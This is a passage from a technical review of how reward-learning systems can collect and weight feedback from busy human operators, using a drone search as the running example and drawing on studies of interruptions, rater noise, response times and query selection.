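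But some breakpoints are better than others. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) asked students to sort digits in a fixed sequence of six steps, which people tend to remember as two groups of three. They interrupted the students before the second, third or fourth step by having them classify letters for two or four seconds. Among the 42 people analyzed, interruptions slowed the second step by 485 milliseconds, the third by 639 and the fourth by 515. Interruptions also raised the rate of sequence errors from 1.5% to 7.3%.

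Hirsch and colleagues expected interruptions between the two groups of steps, just before the fourth step, to do the least harm. These did less harm than interruptions before the third step, but no less than those before the second. The result supports not interrupting just before the last step of a group, but it does not show that the gap between groups is the best time to interrupt. A difference of about 0.15 seconds would hardly matter in a drone search. The errors are more worrying, and their rate did not depend significantly on which step followed the interruption.

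In an experiment reported in *Coordinating the interruption of assembly workers in manufacturing* (Kolbeinsson, Thorvald and Lindblom, 2017), people mounted the two front wheels on pedal cars while a phone in their pocket alerted them to messages. Some alerts came after they had mounted one wheel, and others after they had finished a car. Many people missed the alerts between wheels, but not those between cars. The researchers suggest that people may already have been thinking about the second wheel before they started mounting it. By analogy, a drone console should wait to ask a question until the operator has finished a whole request, and not ask between the operator's choice of a route and its confirmation.

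### A robot that looked before it asked

In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot could find good moments to interrupt a person by looking at them. Forty-two people built wooden structures from instructions on a tablet, with breaks of about six minutes in which they could sit on a couch or use their phones. A mobile robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own building task. It first stopped at a distance, then decided when to approach using a method that differed between groups.

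For one group, the robot waited a random time before interrupting. For another, a classifier used camera images of the person's posture, gaze and nearby objects to judge whether the person was interruptible. For the third, a hidden human watched the video and signaled when to interrupt.

| Result | Random | Classifier | Hidden human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interruptions that came during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
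| Median number of requests ignored per person | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Median time before people began to help, if the robot had found them busy | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Median rating of the robot's timing and considerateness, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

People liked the robot better when it chose when to interrupt, and every difference in the ratings was significant. But the total number of tasks people completed, including those for the robot, did not differ between the groups. With random timing, people protected their own work by ignoring some of the robot's requests. An operator might also protect a search by ignoring questions, and bad timing would then lead to missing feedback.

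The robot itself benefited mostly when the hidden human timed its requests. With the classifier, people did not start helping significantly sooner (p = 0.08) or ignore significantly fewer requests. The comparison also leaves out the time the robot spent watching, on the grounds that it could have looked for someone else to help it. When people were building, the robot watched for an average of 176 seconds under human control and 17 seconds under random timing, so a robot with nobody else to ask would have lost much of its advantage.

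Delaying a question about a drone does less harm than keeping a robot waiting, as long as the operator still remembers what happened. However, Banerjee and colleagues' participants had long, obvious breaks, and even then the two people who controlled the robot disagreed about when to interrupt. Although both had the same instructions, one never interrupted a build, while the other sometimes did near the end. A drone operator who sits at a console throughout the mission would give an observer far fewer cues about when to interrupt.

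### Screens and workbenches

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried all four of McFarlane's methods on their car assemblers. Interruptions slowed assembly under every method, but no method slowed it significantly more than another, though with 24 people in the analysis, the experiment could have been too small to detect modest differences. People responded fastest to immediate alerts and made fewer errors on them than on negotiated ones, but found them stressful. Immediate interruption did much better here than in McFarlane's game.

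One likely reason is that McFarlane's software removed the game instantly, whereas the assemblers could finish tightening a bolt before walking to the message screen, and did so even when told to respond immediately. The half-built car also stayed where it was, so they could see where to continue. Banerjee and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their participants' steady output. Both physical tasks were also fairly simple and did not change during the interruption, while McFarlane had made his game difficult enough for interruptions to cause errors.

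In the drone search, as in McFarlane's game, the situation changes while the operator looks away. But designers could put the question in a side panel that leaves the map visible and doesn't change the cursor or the selected drone. The operator could finish a route before answering, and would still notice a new request from another drone. None of these experiments tested such a panel, and it would not help operators who became absorbed in the questions, as some of Cummings and Mitchell's participants did in adjusting the schedule.

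## How does workload distort feedback, and can the learner correct for it?

Even a program that times its questions well will ask some of them when the operator is busy, and the learner then has to determine how much weight to give the answers. Workload can distort feedback in four ways, and more feedback reliably helps with only one of them.

| Distortion | Example with the search drones | Do more answers help? |
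|---|---|---|
| Random error | The operator misreads the map and picks the worse search pattern | Yes, mistakes in both directions cancel out |
| Systematic bias | The operator approves a pass without looking, to clear the question | No, the average settles on the wrong value |
| Delay | The operator marks a turn as bad half a minute later, when the drone is flying well | No, if long delays keep occurring in the same situations |
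| Missing feedback | The operator ignores every question while two drones report possible sightings | No, the extra answers also come from quiet periods |

Suppose a busy operator picks the better of two search patterns 62% of the time. The majority of 101 independent answers would still be right more than 99% of the time. Collecting more answers doesn't correct bias, however. If the operator really considers 60% of passes good but approves half of all passes without looking, the approval rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. Even with ten thousand ratings, the estimate would stay near 80%.

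### The cost of random error

Load seems to make choices more random. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* describes an experiment in which people learned when to act and when to hold back, with or without an extra load on their working memory. Under load, their choices were more random and depended less on the difference in value between the two actions. In the choice model, this corresponds to a fall in β.

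The cost of such a fall is easy to calculate. Suppose one of two search patterns is better by 1, and the learner starts with even odds on which it is. If the operator picks the better one with probability P, the information in one answer, in bits, is

I = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

One bit would settle the question completely. The β values below are illustrative, not measurements.

| β | Chance of a correct choice | Information per answer | Answers needed per bit |
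|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 bits | 23 |

If load reduces β from 2 to 0.5, the developers need about eleven times as many answers to learn the same amount. The drone operator has time for 22 questions an hour. If each question is about a different pair of patterns, an hour's answers yield about 10 bits at β = 2 but only 1 bit at β = 0.5.

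A lower β may also be the wrong description of a distracted person. It implies that mistakes happen mostly when the options are similar in value, but in the memory experiment choices also became more random when one option was clearly better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated human error by adding noise to the rewards, which mostly flips preferences between similar behaviours, and described this as more nuanced than flipping answers at random. Random flips may be more accurate for an operator who sometimes clicks without looking.

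A learner can allow for such clicks with a lapse rate, ε:

P = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

An operator who answers 30% of questions at random gets 15% of even the most obvious ones wrong. A learner that assumes β = 2 and no lapses assigns a probability of only about 1 in 3,000 to a mistake on a pair whose rewards differ by 4. A single careless click on such a pair would therefore change its reward model considerably.

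### Trusting the answers too much

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used simulated people to test the convention of setting β to 1. The simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or stops in a small navigation task. When the simulated person was unreliable, a learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse at inferring the reward than one that first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback. The learner that estimated β did about as well as one that knew the true value.

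Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues explain why with a short proof. The true reward remains among the most likely explanations for any assumed β if the person always picks the best option, but if the person makes a mistake, its likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

In the example above, each answer adds β to the log-odds of the pattern the operator chose and subtracts it from the other's. Suppose one pattern is two answers ahead. A learner that assumes β = 2 is 98% confident in that pattern, but if β is really 0.5, the pattern is only 73% likely to be right. If the learner assumes 0.5 and β is really 2, it is 73% confident in a conclusion that is 98% likely to be right. Underestimating β leads to unnecessary questions, while overestimating it can train the drones to search badly. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers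 to favor low values when they can't estimate β well.

The best form of feedback also depended on β. Demonstrations gave the learner more information when the simulated person was reliable, but comparisons gave more when the person was erratic, because a comparison leaves fewer uninformative options to choose by accident. This suggests switching to comparisons as workload rises, though the simulations did not account for how long each form takes.

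There is little evidence from human participants. Seven people gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparison questions. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. They had no other task, so we can't infer how reliable a busy operator's comparisons would be.

### Making β depend on load

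If reliability falls as load rises, a learner can give each answer its own β. One simple version is

β(w) = β₀ exp(−kw)

where w is the measured load, from 0 for idle to 1 for overloaded. With β₀ = 2 and k = 1.39, β falls from 2 to 1 at half load and 0.5 at full load.

Letting β depend on workload can change the learner's conclusion as well as its confidence. Suppose the operator prefers a quick single pass in three answers given at full load, and a slow double pass in one answer given while idle. A learner with a fixed β weights all four answers equally and favours the quick pass three to one. A learner with a load-dependent β might give each busy answer a weight of 0.5 and the idle answer a weight of 2, so it narrowly favours the double pass, by 2 to 1.5.

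Developers would have to estimate k for each operator. Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward to pursue and measured how well their feedback followed it. Operators could be tested the same way in a training simulator, by answering questions with known answers at different loads. If the options differ by 1 in reward, thirty answers per load level would estimate β with a 95% margin of about ±1.1 when it is 2 and ±0.7 when it is 0.5, which is just enough to tell the two values apart. At 22 answers an hour, the 60 answers needed for two load levels would take almost three hours.

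Workload is harder to correct for when the situation changes with it, as it usually does. An operator is busiest when a drone has found something, the weather is turning or a battery is low, and may also want something different from the drones at those times. Suppose the operator chooses the double pass 88% of the time in quiet periods and 62% of the time near a possible sighting. β may have fallen from 2 to 0.5 while the double pass is still better by 1, or β may still be 2 while the double pass is now better by only 0.25. Either change would produce the same choices. In the first case the drones should keep making double passes near a sighting, and in the second it hardly matters whether they do.

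More answers from the same missions can't distinguish these explanations. The developers need to vary load while keeping the situation the same, for example by adding requests from other drones in a simulator while one drone searches the same ravine. They could also replay a pair from a busy moment during a quiet one. If the operator then chooses the double pass 88% of the time, load was probably the cause. But by the time of the replay, the operator may know where the walker was, which could affect their choice.

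Lindner and El-Assady list as an open question whether researchers can model the context separately from the person. They also note that B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates mistakes, short-sighted answers and skipped comparisons, is not based on human data. A method that works under simulated load could therefore still fail with real operators.

### Approval by default

Ratings in the crate-sorting experiment were 93% positive when the system prompted for them, which may mean that busy people approve by default. If they did so equally often in every situation, the learner would overrate all behaviour but still rank it correctly. If they do it more in some situations than in others, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the drones fly well on 90% of passes over open moor and 60% of passes over ravines. The operator rates the moor passes carefully, but is so busy during the ravine passes that they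 approve 80% of them without looking. The ravine passes then get 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 92% approval, compared with 90% for the moor passes, so the learner rates the drones' flying higher over ravines.

Fitting a single β would not fix this. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a fitted β partly compensated for short-sightedness but not for excessive optimism about what would happen next. Load also may not always lead to approval. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people under high time pressure judged X-ray images less accurately, but there was no evidence that they relied more on an automated aid. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people tend to give less positive feedback as time goes on, which would make approval less likely late in a shift.

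When operators compare patterns, the program can easily correct for a habit of always clicking "A" by randomly deciding which pattern appears as "A". The habit then favours neither pattern, and the bias becomes random error. For ratings, the program could alternate between asking whether a pass was good and asking whether it needs repeating. An operator who clicks "yes" to everything would then contradict themselves, which the program can detect.

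Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct for bias by giving every answer its own β. A language model estimates the probability, D, that the chosen answer reflects a known bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The learner then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

so that suspect answers count for less. Here k and θ are settings that the developers tune on examples with known correct answers. In the main test, three-quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer. Models trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and 67.6% with the adjusted β. No fixed value could have worked, because multiplying every vote by the same number leaves the majority unchanged.

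The method worked only where the language model could detect the bias. It improved on a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for four types on which the model did little better than guessing.

The labels were also simulated, and each question had a correct answer, whereas the choice of a search pattern has no known correct answer. If a program could reliably detect when the operator had picked the wrong pattern, it would have little need to ask. A program that did this unreliably might discard the operator's most useful knowledge, such as that the walker is diabetic. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. Basing β on load avoids this risk because it doesn't take into account what the operator chose. But Horter and colleagues object to judging the scenario alone, because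 that also discounts people who answered well in difficult circumstances.

### Response times and the drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain quick and slow choices with the drift-diffusion model. A person comparing two search patterns gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers, at +a for pattern A and −a for pattern B. On average, the evidence drifts at a rate v, which is the difference in reward. A strong preference therefore leads to a quick decision. A higher barrier, as in a cautious person, leads to slower but more consistent choices. The model gives

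P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

The first equation is the usual choice model with β = 2a. The second adds information about the strength of a preference. With a = 1, a person chooses the better option 98% of the time if it is better by 2 and almost 100% of the time if it is better by 4, so choices hardly distinguish the two preferences. But the mean decision time is nearly twice as long for the weaker preference.

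Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, estimated v/a by scoring each choice as +1 or −1 and dividing the average score by the average decision time. They fitted the model to people's choices and times in three existing datasets, then simulated a learner searching for each person's favourite option. The learner made fewer errors when it used response times as well as choices, with the greatest benefit for strong preferences.

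*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the approach to neural-network reward models. Its learner predicts the average response time for each pair, so nobody has to answer the same question repeatedly, and small errors in this prediction have little effect on the estimated reward. It clearly outperformed a learner that used only choices on pairs of images, but the choices and times were simulated with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes.

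Tests on recorded response times have had mixed results. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used data from 42 people choosing between foods. Given 16 example choices from people outside the training data, its program predicted those people's other choices with 63.1% accuracy. Adding response times raised the accuracy to 70.5%.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used only the order of response times, and compared them only within similar conditions, such as answers from the same person. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data that a choice-only learner needed. But it performed poorly with real response times from 227 crowdworkers comparing texts. The researchers suspect that having to rate the strength of each preference and justify it made the workers' times uninformative. If so, a little extra work was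 enough to distort response times even though these workers had only one job.

### A delay that means something else

A busy operator can violate the model's assumptions in two opposite ways. Hurrying lowers the barrier, so a weak preference produces a quick answer. Attending to a drone first adds time to the response that is unrelated to the question. The table shows the estimate v/a that would result in each case, with v and a scaled so that one unit of time is ten seconds.

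| Operator | True difference, v | Barrier, a | Correct choices | Mean time | Estimate, v/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, weak preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 7.6 s | 1 |
| Calm, strong preference | 4 | 1 | Almost 100% | 2.5 s | 4 |
| Hurried, weak preference | 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.6 s | 4 |
| Strong preference, but spends 24 s on a drone first | 4 | 1 | Almost 100% | 26.5 s | 0.4 |

The learner would mistake the hurried operator's weak preference for a strong one and give the least reliable answers the most weight. It would underestimate the distracted operator's preference by a factor of ten. These errors would not reliably cancel out.

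Both effects have some experimental support. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports that people under time pressure needed less evidence before choosing and gathered it faster. *Dual-Task Interference in a Simulated Driving Environment* (Abbas-Zadeh, Hossein-Zadeh and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) found that people reacted more slowly both in changing lanes and in classifying images when they did the two together than when they did either alone. Researchers also use slow responses to a buzzer as a sign of high workload, as in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, where people had to keep three, five or seven simulated drones refuelled.

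The learner could correct for hurry if it were the only distortion. The share of correct choices gives 2av and the timing gives v/a, so their product is 2v², which doesn't depend on the barrier. For the hurried operator, this is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so v = 1, which is correct. The method would also help separate carelessness from indifference, which choices alone can't do. But it requires many answers at the same load, and in Li and colleagues' simulations an estimator of this kind performed less consistently than the simpler ratio. It also fails for the distracted operator, giving about 1.2 instead of 4.

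The best way to keep distraction out of response times is to start the clock when the operator opens the question, and to discard the time but keep the answer if the operator does anything else before answering. Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to filter out times when a person wasn't paying attention. Comparing times only between answers from the same operator at similar workloads, as Kaufmann and colleagues' method allows, would remove some of the remaining distortion. No study described here tested response times as a sign of preference in people doing a second job, so for now it seems safer to learn from operators' choices and ignore their response times.

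### Late ratings

When people rate a continuous stream of behaviour, the learner has to work out which moment each rating refers to. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) gives a typical lag of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for reaction time. The method it describes, COACH, shifts each rating back by a fixed number of steps and lets its effect fade gradually over earlier actions. TAMER, an older method that *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reviews, uses a probability distribution over delays, f. If a rating arrives at time t, an action that lasted from s₁ to s₂ gets the share

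credit = ∫ f(d) dd, from d = t − s₂ to d = t − s₁

This works for a person who watches continuously. Suppose the drone operator reacts in half a second when free, but 60% of the time has to finish a request first, which takes another 24 seconds on average. About 40% of the ratings would then refer to behaviour more than ten seconds old, and 5% to behaviour more than a minute old. A learner with the correct distribution of delays would spread each rating over several manoeuvres and learn little about any of them.

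A fixed shift would be worse, because long delays happen mostly in difficult moments. If a drone turns the wrong way near a possible sighting, the operator will deal with the sighting first and press "bad" once the drone is cruising again. The learner would wrongly apply that feedback to the cruising each time this happened. Some learning programs pause after each step to wait for feedback, but a drone can't keep searching if it has to hover after every turn.

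It is better to remove the ambiguity at the console, either by letting the operator click on the part of the flight path they mean or by showing the pass that the question refers to. The delay then affects only how well the operator remembers the pass. The extra click takes time, but probably less than collecting enough ratings to compensate for the ambiguity. Takeovers can also come late, but they need separate treatment because the operator's reaction changes the behaviour itself.

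### Missing answers

Suppose the program asks the operator to rate 100 passes in quiet periods and 100 in busy ones. The operator rates 80 of the quiet passes and 10 of the busy ones, approving 90% of the quiet passes they rate but only 50% of the busy ones. Of the 90 ratings, 77 are positive, which suggests an approval rate of 86%. If the operator had rated all 200 passes and approved the same share in each period, the rate would have been 70%.

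Recommender systems have the same problem, because people choose which films to rate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) corrects for this with a standard statistical method, dividing each rating by its propensity, the probability of observing it. Each rating from a quiet period then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 ratings, and each one from a busy period as 1/0.1 = 10. The weighted approvals total 72 × 1.25 + 5 × 10 = 140 out of 200, which is the correct 70%.

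The correction makes the estimate less stable. If the operator had answered one of the ten busy questions differently, the result would have moved by five percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, the 90 weighted ratings are only as informative as 36 equally weighted ones. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) describes this variance as a severe problem when selection is strong. Developers can cap the weights, as *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) mentions, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 4, the estimate in the example would be 79%.

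Propensities are also hard to estimate, because analysts usually have no control over which ratings are missing. Drone developers have more control, since they decide when to ask. If they choose some moments at random and log every unanswered question and the load at the time, they can estimate how the response rate depends on load. That still isn't enough if operators answer mainly when something annoys them, because the propensity then depends on the rating itself. Weighting also can't correct for loads at which operators never answer, because there are no ratings from those loads to weight.

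When an operator doesn't answer, a sensible default is to leave the policy unchanged, as COACH does. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a missing thumbs-up may mean the person disliked the response or just didn't react. On three datasets, methods that corrected for either who reacts or the ambiguity of a missing reaction did better than a naive method, and one that corrected for both did best.

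Weighting restores the balance between situations but can't supply the information that the busy answers lack. If β is 2 in quiet periods and 0.5 in busy ones, 80 answers to comparisons in quiet periods would contain about 38 bits in total, and 10 in busy periods would contain less than half a bit. A learner that gives the busy answers ten times the weight must also report that its estimates for the passes they represent are very uncertain. Otherwise the drones will treat those estimates as reliable in the situations where the operator has the least time to correct them.

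## Which questions are worth an operator's time?

A drone operator who can answer only 22 questions an hour has no time for questions that provide little information about the reward. In active reward learning, the program therefore selects the question whose answer should narrow down the candidate rewards most, updates their probabilities based on the answer, and repeats the process.

Choosing questions carefully can save operators a lot of time. In a simulation described in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner that asked random comparison questions needed 958 to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. Choosing questions by expected information gain reduced this to 563, and a method called boundary lookahead reduced it to 413. At 22 questions an hour, that is 44, 26 and 19 hours of supervision. But the advantage of information gain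 shrank as the reward depended on more features, and in the most complex case it needed more questions than random choice did. Developers should compare any such method with random questions before they rely on it.

### Useful and easy questions

The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists it among the common ways to choose comparisons. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two uncertainties:

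information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for an answer as unpredictable as a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the operator will say. The second is the operator's uncertainty, averaged over the rewards they might have in mind. The best question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the operator can give with confidence.

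Suppose β = 2 and the learner assigns equal probability to the operator mainly wanting thoroughness and mainly wanting speed. The table compares three possible questions for the operator.

| Question | Learner's uncertainty | Operator's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search at 50 metres or 51? | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| Search the ravine or circle the car park? | 0.13 bits | 0.13 bits | 0 |
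| Make a double pass or a single pass? | 1.00 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.87 bits |

The operator can't tell the two options in the first question apart, so the answer will be random whatever they want. The second question is easy, but operators who want thoroughness and operators who want speed would both choose the ravine, so the answer doesn't distinguish them. In the third, the double pass is better by 2 for an operator who wants thoroughness and worse by 2 for one who wants speed, so the answer almost certainly shows which the operator wants.

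A learner that scored questions only by its own uncertainty would rate the first and third equally. An older criterion, volume removal, has the same fault. It favours questions whose answers are expected to remove the most probability from the candidate rewards, but it measures this before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. An answer chosen at random halves the probability of every candidate, which counts as much as eliminating half the candidates. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this criterion.

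One study compared information gain and volume removal as criteria for choosing questions. Fifteen people judged simulated driving and throwing, and 12 judged a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. However, volume removal is a weak baseline. With simulated people, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers further, and would also spare a drone operator from struggling to choose between similar options.

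The participants had no other work to do. The formula also takes the operator's uncertainty from a model, which may be wrong. If load has reduced β to 0.5 and the model does not account for this, the double-pass question yields only 0.16 bits, less than a fifth of the predicted amount.

### The cost of asking

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer. The program scores each question by its information gain minus its penalty, asks the one with the highest score, and stops when every question has a negative score. They prove that this is the right time to stop, because the information a question can provide shrinks on average as the program learns more. If no question is worth asking now, no series of later questions will be.

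The proof assumes that the same questions will be available later and will be just as burdensome for the operator. But in the drone search, an operator who is rerouting two drones may be free in a minute, and a drone may do something new that is worth asking about. So when the score is negative, the program should wait and check again rather than stop permanently.

Subtracting the operator's time from the information gained also requires a rate for converting seconds into bits. *Beyond Labels* (2026) avoids this by choosing the question with the most expected bits per unit of effort or response time. Suppose a comparison gives 0.47 bits in 6 seconds, and ranking three search patterns gives 1 bit in 15 seconds. The comparison gives more bits per second of answering. But if the operator needs 10 seconds to recover from either question, the ranking gives 0.040 bits per second in total and the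 comparison only 0.029. Recovery time therefore favours fewer, more informative questions, unless longer questions also take longer to recover from, as the research on interruptions suggests.

A more basic objection to counting bits is that some information can't change what the drones do. Every drone has to take off, for instance, so learning how much the operator values take-off is pointless. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that incur a fixed penalty each time they observe a reward. An optimal program observes a reward only when the information should improve its later decisions by more than the penalty.

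This value is hard to calculate because an answer may be worthless on its own but useful with others. Suppose the learner assigns a 90% probability to a double pass being better than a single pass by 1, and a 10% probability to its being worse by 1, and that β = 1. One answer against the double pass would lower the 90% to 77%, so the drones would still make double passes. A program that considers one question at a time would therefore assign no value to asking. But three answers against the double pass would lower the probability to 31%, and the drones would switch to single passes. The chance of this is about 6%, and the average gain from asking all three questions is about 0.02 per pass. That is negligible for one search but adds up to about 22 points over a thousand passes.

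Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many answers it would take to change the program's decision, and compare their total cost with the expected loss from never asking again. The number of future missions also matters, because a question that is not worth asking for a single search may be worth asking if a whole fleet will use the answer for years.

### Questions about what earlier teaching missed

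The program should learn what it can from existing records before it asks anything. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner gains the most information by collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards. This order works best because the program can aim its questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear, but it can't control the demonstrations in the same way.

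Demonstrations can also mislead the learner. An operator who flies a drone by hand along a ravine may concentrate on covering the ground and pay little attention to a nearby power line. The learner may infer that the operator doesn't mind flying close to power lines, and then need several questions to correct the error.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing the features of a task into three groups. The learner keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about features the person controlled consistently, discards what it learned about features the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have almost no effect on the reward. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically leads to questions about them. Before asking, the robot can also tell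 the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

Twelve people tested the method by answering questions about how a simulated robot arm should carry a mug of coffee. Each person used four versions of the system: one with the revised starting beliefs, one with explanations, one with both, and one with neither. In each version, they answered ten comparisons for each of two neglected features. The revised beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

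Explanations significantly lowered NASA-TLX workload scores (p = 0.002), while the revised beliefs had no significant effect (p = 0.985). This makes sense because every version had the same number of questions, so better-aimed questions helped the learner get more from people's answers without reducing their effort. However, people did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

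An explanation such as "compare these for distance from the power line" might save a drone operator more time than it takes to read. But it could also discourage the operator from using knowledge that the program lacks. In simulations with one neglected feature, learning with explanations improved quickly and then got worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. Explanations may therefore be best used only for the first few questions about a feature.

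The experiment was also easier than real use because the researchers told participants which four goals to pursue and told the program which features had been neglected. In the simulations, where the program had to infer the neglected features, it sometimes discarded good information.

Merker and colleagues also compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Comparisons were much less physically demanding, scoring 3.8 against 31.7 on the NASA-TLX scale. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for corrections, not a significant difference, and excluding physical demand narrowed the gap to 20.1 and 22.7. An operator at a console does little physical work with either method, so the study gives little reason to expect comparisons to be less tiring there.

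### Choosing the form of feedback

A program that collects ratings has to offer either a choice of good or bad, or a scale. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), 90 crowdworkers judged 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the last 100 clips repeated the first 100.

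| Rating | Same answer to the same clip |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

Even if a difference of two points counts as agreement, two random scores would agree only about 40% of the time, whereas two random answers of good or bad would match 50% of the time. The workers who gave scores took only 34 seconds longer over the whole task, or about a sixth of a second per clip.

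The extra detail helped only after processing. Robots trained on the raw scores did slightly worse than robots trained on good-or-bad ratings. Yu and colleagues then used a filter that sorts each person's scores into a high group and a low group and gives more weight to clear cases. Robots trained with the filter earned 4.2 points more than those trained on good-or-bad ratings, on a scale from −50 to 14. But the filter needs about 20 scores from each person to start, which would take nearly an hour of questions in the drone search. The workers also had no other tasks. For a busy operator, good-or-bad ratings seem the safer choice until someone tests both methods with busy operators.

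A program can also choose among very different forms of feedback. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. The robot first groups similar situations and asks most often about the groups where recent feedback contradicted its model. It then chooses a form of feedback, such as approval, a correction or a demonstration. A form scores higher if the person is likely to respond, if it takes them little effort, and if the model agreed well with the feedback after the form's last use. Rarely used forms get a bonus.

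In four simulated tasks, this method caused about as many side effects as the alternatives, or fewer. The alternatives included always using the form of feedback that takes the least effort and always using the one most likely to get a response. Corrections worked well on their own, but someone had to watch the robot constantly to give them. The simulations included no real people and assumed that feedback was immediate and accurate, and that the effort each form takes and the chance of a response never changed. None of these assumptions would hold for an operator with four drones.

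Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, also choose among forms, but to help a robot with its current task, not to teach it a reward. The robot samples many possible continuations of its movement. If they fall into two clear groups, such as passing a ridge on the left or the right, a choice between two buttons is enough. If they spread in all directions, the person may have to take over. Each form of help gets the score

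V = λ(1 − u)

where u is the share of the robot's uncertainty that would remain after the help, and λ is lower for forms that take more effort. Hagenow and Shah set λ by hand to 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for a takeover.

These penalties are mild. The formula treats a takeover as removing all uncertainty, so a takeover always scores 0.862. The robot therefore asks for one whenever its own uncertainty exceeds about 14% of the maximum, unless another form of feedback scores higher. That threshold may suit someone standing beside one robot. For a drone operator, setting λ to 0.5 would raise it to 50%.

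Ten people helped a robot arm pick up a part, fit it into a holder and drop it in the right bin, using both REALM and a baseline that asked for a takeover whenever the robot was uncertain. Everyone finished the task both ways, but REALM required significantly less time and input. Part of the reduction in input comes from the measure, which counted a moment of takeover as five times as much input as a moment of correction. NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly, so switching between forms of input did not noticeably add to the workload, and giving less input did not noticeably reduce it. Seven of the ten preferred REALM.

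### LinUCB-QG and the price of workload

All of these methods take the burden of a question as given. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) estimates it from data for a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot has six ways to pick up a piece of food with a fork, and can ask the person which to use. The paper's method, LinUCB-QG, decides when to ask.

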